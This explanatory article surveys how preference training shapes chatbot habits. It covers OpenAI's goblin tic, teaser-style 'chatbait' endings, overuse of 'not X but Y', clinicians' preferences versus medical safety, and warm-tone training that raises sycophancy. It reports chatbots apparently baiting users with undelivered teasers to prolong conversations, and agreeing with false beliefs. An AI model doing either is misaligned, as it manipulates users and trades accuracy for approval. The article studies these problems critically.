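Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentions of goblins rise from 100 to 500 per 10,000 Nerdy responses, and from 1.3 to 6.5 per 10,000 other responses. Both rates are five times as high as before, but goblins are still about 77 times as common in Nerdy responses. A verbal tic can therefore spread across the whole product and still look like a quirk of one personality.

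Verbal tics can also spread through reused responses. Developers often turn a model's own responses into example answers for further training, as Meta did with Llama 3. If a playful response that scores well happens to mention a goblin and becomes an example, the model learns to mention goblins even where nothing rewards it. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI adds that preference data can spread a tic in the same way, which could happen even if raters were indifferent to the word.

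GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This fits the explanation that reused responses spread the habit. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have contributed directly. OpenAI has not reported training an otherwise identical model without that reward, which would show how much of the habit the reward caused.

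The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the two words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

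### Teaser endings

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit began comparing answers that ended by hinting at something even better. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer to a user's question about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without naming it. Another answer offered to reveal a "life changing hack". Some users complained that the promised information never came or did not exist.

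OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3 Instant, a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model. In the launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company promised fewer caveats and fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." The post did not mention teasers, although its sample answers contained some. An answer about baseball ended with an offer to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". Such teasers were not new, since the older GPT-5.2 Instant had ended its answer to the same question with a similar offer.

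In mid-March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant. According to the release note, quoted in TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026), the update "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", with examples including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The quoted note does not explain where the phrasing came from.

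Many users assumed that OpenAI wanted to keep them talking. MediaCat points out that more regular use would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers, and suggests that the model may have learned to write teasers because people in tests replied to them. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat's request for comment and has not confirmed that it optimised for engagement or that users' preferences produced the teasers, so both explanations are conjectures.

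If engagement was the cause of the teasers, side-by-side comparisons were probably not how it shaped them. A user picks a response before writing the next message, so the choice cannot record whether a teaser drew a reply. An A/B test can measure that. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had won an A/B test, and staff had found it too eager to keep people talking. But user feedback does not always push models to prolong conversations, as Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions showed.

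Another possibility is that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. The post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes tests of models without a system prompt. GPT-5 models produced no teasers in 450 answers to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced them in ChatGPT. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced none in 864 answers to more varied questions. In ChatGPT itself, the yard question still produced a teaser on 16 March but not on 17 March. Teasers also seemed to start and stop in several models at once, although the researcher calls this timing speculative.

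These results make a change to the prompt the likely cause, but they don't rule out training. The researcher counted ordinary offers of further help separately from teasers, and GPT-5.4 mini made such offers in 70.6% of its answers. OpenAI's note treats some "If you want…" endings as teasers, so a broader definition would probably have raised the teaser count. A prompt can also bring out something that training has rewarded, as the Nerdy prompt did with goblins. The researcher concedes that reinforcement learning may have made the habit easy to trigger by accident.

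After the update, a user still complained in *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that GPT-5.6 keeps suggesting next steps even when the user's custom instructions forbid it. A single complaint does not show how common the problem is.

### How often models write "not X but Y"

*The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an article in The Atlantic (Oremus, 2026), calls the third habit negative parallelism. An old example is football coach Vince Lombardi's line "winning isn't everything; it's the only thing". Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour at OpenAI, acknowledged to Oremus that ChatGPT uses such phrasing too often and said the company was working to give it a broader repertoire.

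How often "not X but Y" appears depends on which forms one counts. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimates that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. The construction has also spread in business. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents in 2025. According to Oremus, that was more than four times the 2023 figure.

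*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) measured two related forms in research papers. For the study, several models wrote papers on language technology from only the titles and abstracts of papers published in 2019. The table shows uses per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

| Writer | "X rather than Y" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
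| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The GPT models worked from 200 papers and the Claude models from 45 of them, so small differences mean little. But GPT-6 Sol clearly still has the habit, using "rather than" about 18 times as often as the original authors. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite a comparison of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used a wider group of corrective phrases about 12 times as often as people.

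The habit also appears in Chinese. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models, including a version of GPT-5.6. The models used *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. These multiples are uncertain because the human writers answered different prompts and their texts contained only 38 examples of the construction.

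Many of these contrasts were unnecessary. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has bought a faster processor and seen no improvement, but adds little if nobody has mentioned the processor. Peng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 307 of the models' uses, and then audited the labels. Only 1.3% of the uses were wrong or misleading, but 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses.

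There is little evidence on the newest models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed studies, company documents and user reports on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026. They collected no model responses of their own and found few comparable measurements of recent releases. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models, while several users thought Claude Opus 5.5 wrote more clearly or less formulaically than they had come to expect. Few of these accounts include the prompts and answers needed to check them.

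### Why models might write this way

Models learned the construction from human text, but that alone does not explain why they use it more than people do. Peng and colleagues examined 12 versions of small open models at different stages of training. In all five model families, the version trained on example answers used the Mandarin construction more often than the base model. In the two families with a preference-tuned version, that version used it even more often. Ten of the 12 versions still used it less than the human writers did, so something in the commercial models' training must have had a much larger effect.

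Raters are one possible source of ChatGPT's "not X but Y" sentences. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told Oremus that raters may have given them high marks. Such sentences can seem nuanced, as if the model had considered an obvious description and found a better one.

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for this preference in four public datasets of comparisons, two judged by people and two by GPT models. The table shows how a response's odds of being chosen change when it contains each form, after adjusting for length. A value of 1 means no difference.

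| Form | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X rather than Y | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| Not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In the human-judged data, "rather than" raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to between 55% and 58%. As with lists and agreement, strong training could turn an advantage of this size into a habit. But the raters liked "instead of" about as much. Between 2019 and 2026, that phrase became less common in research papers, while "rather than" became seven times as common. Perhaps raters were rewarding explanations that compare alternatives, whatever the wording.

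Reward models also favour sentences that contain the construction. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences containing "rather than Y" and replaced that clause with one of the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models from one family preferred the original sentence in 67% to 71% of cases. Because each sentence had only one replacement, the test cannot distinguish a preference for the contrast from a preference for what the original clause said.

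AI judges can also reward contrasts that the context does not call for. Peng and colleagues cite a commentary claiming that Lionel Messi's World Cup title came "not because he finally won" but through two decades of effort. Nobody had suggested that he won it for that reason, and a team does take the title by winning the final. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to a reordered version because it read "smoothly and passionately". Across many pairs, its preference for the contrast was no weaker when it was unneeded.

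These preferences do not show that comparisons caused the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B used "rather than" no more often at the end of training than after it was trained on example answers. The later training included preference tuning and rewards for answers that a program can check. But GPT-4o had judged Tülu's comparisons and only slightly favoured "rather than", so the test is weak evidence about models trained on human choices.

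Some experts told Oremus that models use the construction simply because it is easy to predict. After "This is", the words "not just" are a safer continuation than any particular description. The model can then name something obvious, reject it, and finish with something more striking. This may help explain "It's not X, it's Y", but not "X, not Y" or "X rather than Y", which put the preferred description first. GPT-6 Sol used "X, not Y" about 30 times as often as the 2019 papers did. If ease of prediction were enough to explain the overuse, base models should show it too, but Peng and colleagues' base models did not.

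Training on AI-written text could keep the habit going. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language web pages and found that negative parallelism rose from 0.87 to 1.9 uses per 10,000 words between the start of 2023 and the start of 2024. Later models may pick up the habit from such pages, from example answers written by earlier models, and from AI judges that favour the construction. Like the reuse of goblin responses, such training would explain how the habit persists and spreads between companies, but not how it began.

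Zamaraeva and colleagues propose training for honesty as another origin. A model can appear careful by naming a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". They found some support in the UltraFeedback dataset, whose creators had randomly assigned instructions to the models that wrote its responses. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and made "not only X but Y" less common. The experiment makes the idea plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the models date from 2023 and an instruction in a prompt is different from a reward in training.

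Whatever the habit's origin, comparisons are badly suited to correcting it, because raters can miss a repeated construction as easily as a repeated word. Two of the paper's authors, judging sentences without knowing their sources, found about one in ten uses of "rather than" in 2026 papers annoying. If each use has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, a text with eight uses has a 57% chance of annoying them at least once.

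OpenAI could examine contrasts as it examined goblins, by checking which reward signals give higher scores to responses that contain them within the same task. Fixing the problem would be harder, because suppressing one form may not reduce the total. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers, it used "rather than" slightly less often, but its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words. Filtering out every contrast would also remove the useful ones, which made up 45.9% of the uses that Peng and colleagues classified.

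## Medical answers: whether the preferred response is the safer one

A polished but wrong answer to a medical question can injure someone, while needless contrasts and irrelevant mentions of goblins mostly annoy people. Medicine is also a good field for testing what comparisons measure, because clinicians can judge whether an answer is accurate and safe separately from whether they prefer it.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed both kinds of judgement using data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate models' answers to medical questions. The data includes 26,804 side-by-side comparisons by more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. Their figures support this for the ranking of models, but much less for individual choices.

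### Preference scores and failure rates

About 42% of the 9,236 prompts resembled clinical vignettes, short descriptions of a patient's case. The others included questions about treatment, guidelines and test results. Clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness (the avoidance of dangerous recommendations). A rating of −1 means the answer could mislead, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both ratings as failures.

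The table shows six of the 12 models for which they list results. The preference score comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
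| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

By these scores, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Llama 3.3 about 79% of the time, even though GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as popular as GPT-OSS and much safer.

Elhassan and colleagues describe a negative association between preference and safety, and one of their graphs shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. However, the figures they list for the 12 models give a correlation between preference score and failure rate of −0.06 for harmlessness and −0.17 for accuracy, both too close to zero to show a relationship. A hospital should therefore not choose a model by its preference ranking, but the ranking is not evidence that clinicians favour dangerous answers.

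The models also received different cases. Those that can read images more often had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and GPT-4o failed on 53.3% of these. Hard cases raise a model's failure rate but need not lower its preference score, because its opponent answers the same case. An uneven mix of cases could therefore make the preference and safety rankings differ even if clinicians always chose the safer answer. Llama 3.3's perfect record on accuracy is probably based on few ratings, since the confidence interval for its average extends past the top of the scale.

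### What clinicians thought of the answers they chose

Looking within each comparison is more informative because the case and the clinician stay the same. About 5,160 comparisons include the clinician's ratings of both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

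When clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time, and when they rated one as less harmful, they chose it 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise instead that 39% to 46% of choices carried no positive safety signal, because the chosen answer was rated no higher than the other. Most of those were ties, and a clinician who considers two answers equally safe can reasonably pick the clearer one.

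These figures may still exaggerate how well choices follow accuracy. The same clinician chose between the answers and rated them, so liking an answer may have led the clinician to rate it as more accurate. Separate clinicians would have to rate the answers to rule this out.

The researchers also tested how well different features predicted the choices, using a measure called McFadden's pseudo-R²:

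`R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features) / (log-likelihood without them)`

The score is 0 if the features do not help predict choices and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length combined with ratings of clarity and completeness scored 0.588, and all the features combined scored 0.731. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that these explain slightly more of the choices than safety does.

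It is odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, where advice on chest pain is dangerous if it leaves out when to call an ambulance. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since combining them raises the score only moderately. The result is therefore weak evidence that clinicians put presentation ahead of safety.

### Longer cases and longer answers

The models did much worse on longer vignettes, but they hardly became more cautious.

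| Share of answers | Shorter vignettes | Longer vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy failures | 23.7% | 38.7% |
| Harmlessness failures | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Escalation, such as referral to urgent care | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Refusal | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Safe abstention | 0.16% | 0.00% |

These rates must come from a different selection of answers than the overall results, because both harmlessness figures exceed the highest rate listed for any single model (18.0%). The researchers also detected caution with simple text rules, which can miss unusual wording, and they do not report how many cases called for escalation, which questions about guidelines usually don't. Refusal and escalation explained almost none of the clinicians' choices, but behaviour this rare could not have explained much even if clinicians strongly disliked it.

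Winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones, as in public arena votes. Longer answers also failed about twice as often as shorter ones, at 49.6% against 24.1% for accuracy and 49.7% against 22.6% for harmlessness. Difficult cases call for longer answers, so length did not necessarily cause the failures.

Elhassan and colleagues write that preference is negatively associated with safety for both short and long vignettes. But the correlations they publish are grouped by the length of the answers, not the vignettes, and only one of the four is negative. Among short answers, preference correlated at 0.62 with accuracy and 0.25 with harmlessness. Among long answers, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14. Perhaps clinicians notice errors in short answers but miss them in long ones. That would be a serious weakness of comparisons, since training on them tends to make answers longer.

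The researchers suggest using the ratings to correct the ranking. If a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other as more accurate or less harmful, the researchers reverse the recorded choice and fit the Bradley-Terry model again. This changed the order of the models, although by the figures above it reversed at most about 6% of the choices. A developer could use the same rule to clean training data. The researchers did not train a model on the clinicians' choices, so the study cannot show whether such training would make medical answers less safe. They also did not track patient outcomes.

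### Training models to sound warmer

If comparisons push an assistant towards a warmer tone, that tone may cause problems of its own. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured these problems in five models: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real conversations in a warmer tone, then trained the models to imitate the rewrites. The instructions for rewriting, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to reassure users and validate their feelings without changing the facts.

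The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

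The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| Message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, higher than most of these averages. Even so, the warm models did worst with people who were sad or mistaken, who may especially need a correct answer.

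Training on any new set of responses can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations. Error rates after cold training ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Differences in length did not explain the result either.

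Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study did not include a version trained on the conversations in their original tone. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, with and without warm rewriting. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

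| Test | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 6.7 |

In these models, the training data lowered accuracy and the warmth added almost nothing to the loss. That is good reason to doubt the earlier study's results for its smallest models, which had no cold control. It doesn't explain why larger models trained on the same conversations got worse with warm responses but not with cold ones. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for the medical and misconception tests, which leave less room for a warm tone to make an answer unclear than the free text that Ibrahim and colleagues scored. Warmth probably does reduce accuracy somewhat, though perhaps by less than the earlier study suggests.

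Neither study tests side-by-side comparison. The warm models learned from example answers, without raters or a reward model. Training on comparisons might make a model warmer and also penalise its mistakes, since raters tend to reward truthfulness as well as agreement.

Some evidence suggests that users dislike assistants that put accuracy before agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people discuss policy or improve an email with one of several versions of GPT-5.4 mini that differed in their instructions. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, and trusted it less. They did not rate openly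 sycophantic versions any higher than the one without special instructions.

### Experts with time to judge

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site where clinicians also compare models. They enter their own questions and spend a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers. The site had collected 1,571 comparisons by November 2025. Adjusting for style changed the ranking very little (scores with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96), which suggests that the clinicians were mostly responding to something other than format.

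Formatting was still associated with which answer was preferred. When two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more bold text had a 65% chance of being preferred, and the one with one standard deviation more lists had a 40% chance. These estimates are imprecise, and bold text and lists often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others, but length had no clear effect after adjustment for the other features.

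Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. Both answers may have been correct, so the smaller share for accuracy does not mean that clinicians cared less about it. Wu, Wu and colleagues had no independent measure of correctness and acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could win.

A small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gave raters the material they needed to check the answers. The raters called the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer that an automatic judge had scored as more correct. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

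Careful comparisons also seem to produce better reward models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each pair, explained their choice in writing and could look up facts online. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely.

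A reward model trained on these comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which includes plain correct answers paired with showier wrong ones. The best earlier model scored 70.1%. Wang and colleagues did not train the same model on hurried raters' choices, so the careful procedure may not account for the whole gain. The procedure also did not remove wording preferences, such as the raters' liking for "rather than".

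### Asking about accuracy separately

Developers can also ask raters about accuracy and tone separately. Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether this helps in *Style Over Substance*. They planted errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, in answers to 40 general questions. Crowdworkers and 20 people with master's degrees, whom the study calls experts, compared the answers, giving an overall verdict in one version and judging accuracy, helpfulness and language separately in another. The table shows how often a short correct answer would beat a short one with several major errors, as calculated from the published ratings with a tie counted as half a win.

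| Raters | Overall verdict | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% | 51% |
| Experts | 76% | 81% |

Asking about accuracy did not help the crowdworkers, who probably hadn't noticed the errors. The experts' figures are uncertain, because their overall verdict is based on only 200 comparisons. Still, a separate question seems useful only if the rater can answer it.

NVIDIA's earlier datasets suggest that guided raters can judge correctness separately from length. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters scored several qualities of each response, and their helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters compared pairs of responses and were told to focus on substance. Only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned qualities linked to sycophancy. However, people do not always know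 why they prefer a response, and raters told to ignore style are unlikely to cite it.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Raters see the correct answer beside the two responses and must judge correctness first. They may consider length, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. This should stop a wrong answer from winning on style, but style could still decide many comparisons because ties in accuracy can be common. In the MOOVE data, clinicians rated both answers as equally accurate 36.9% of the time.
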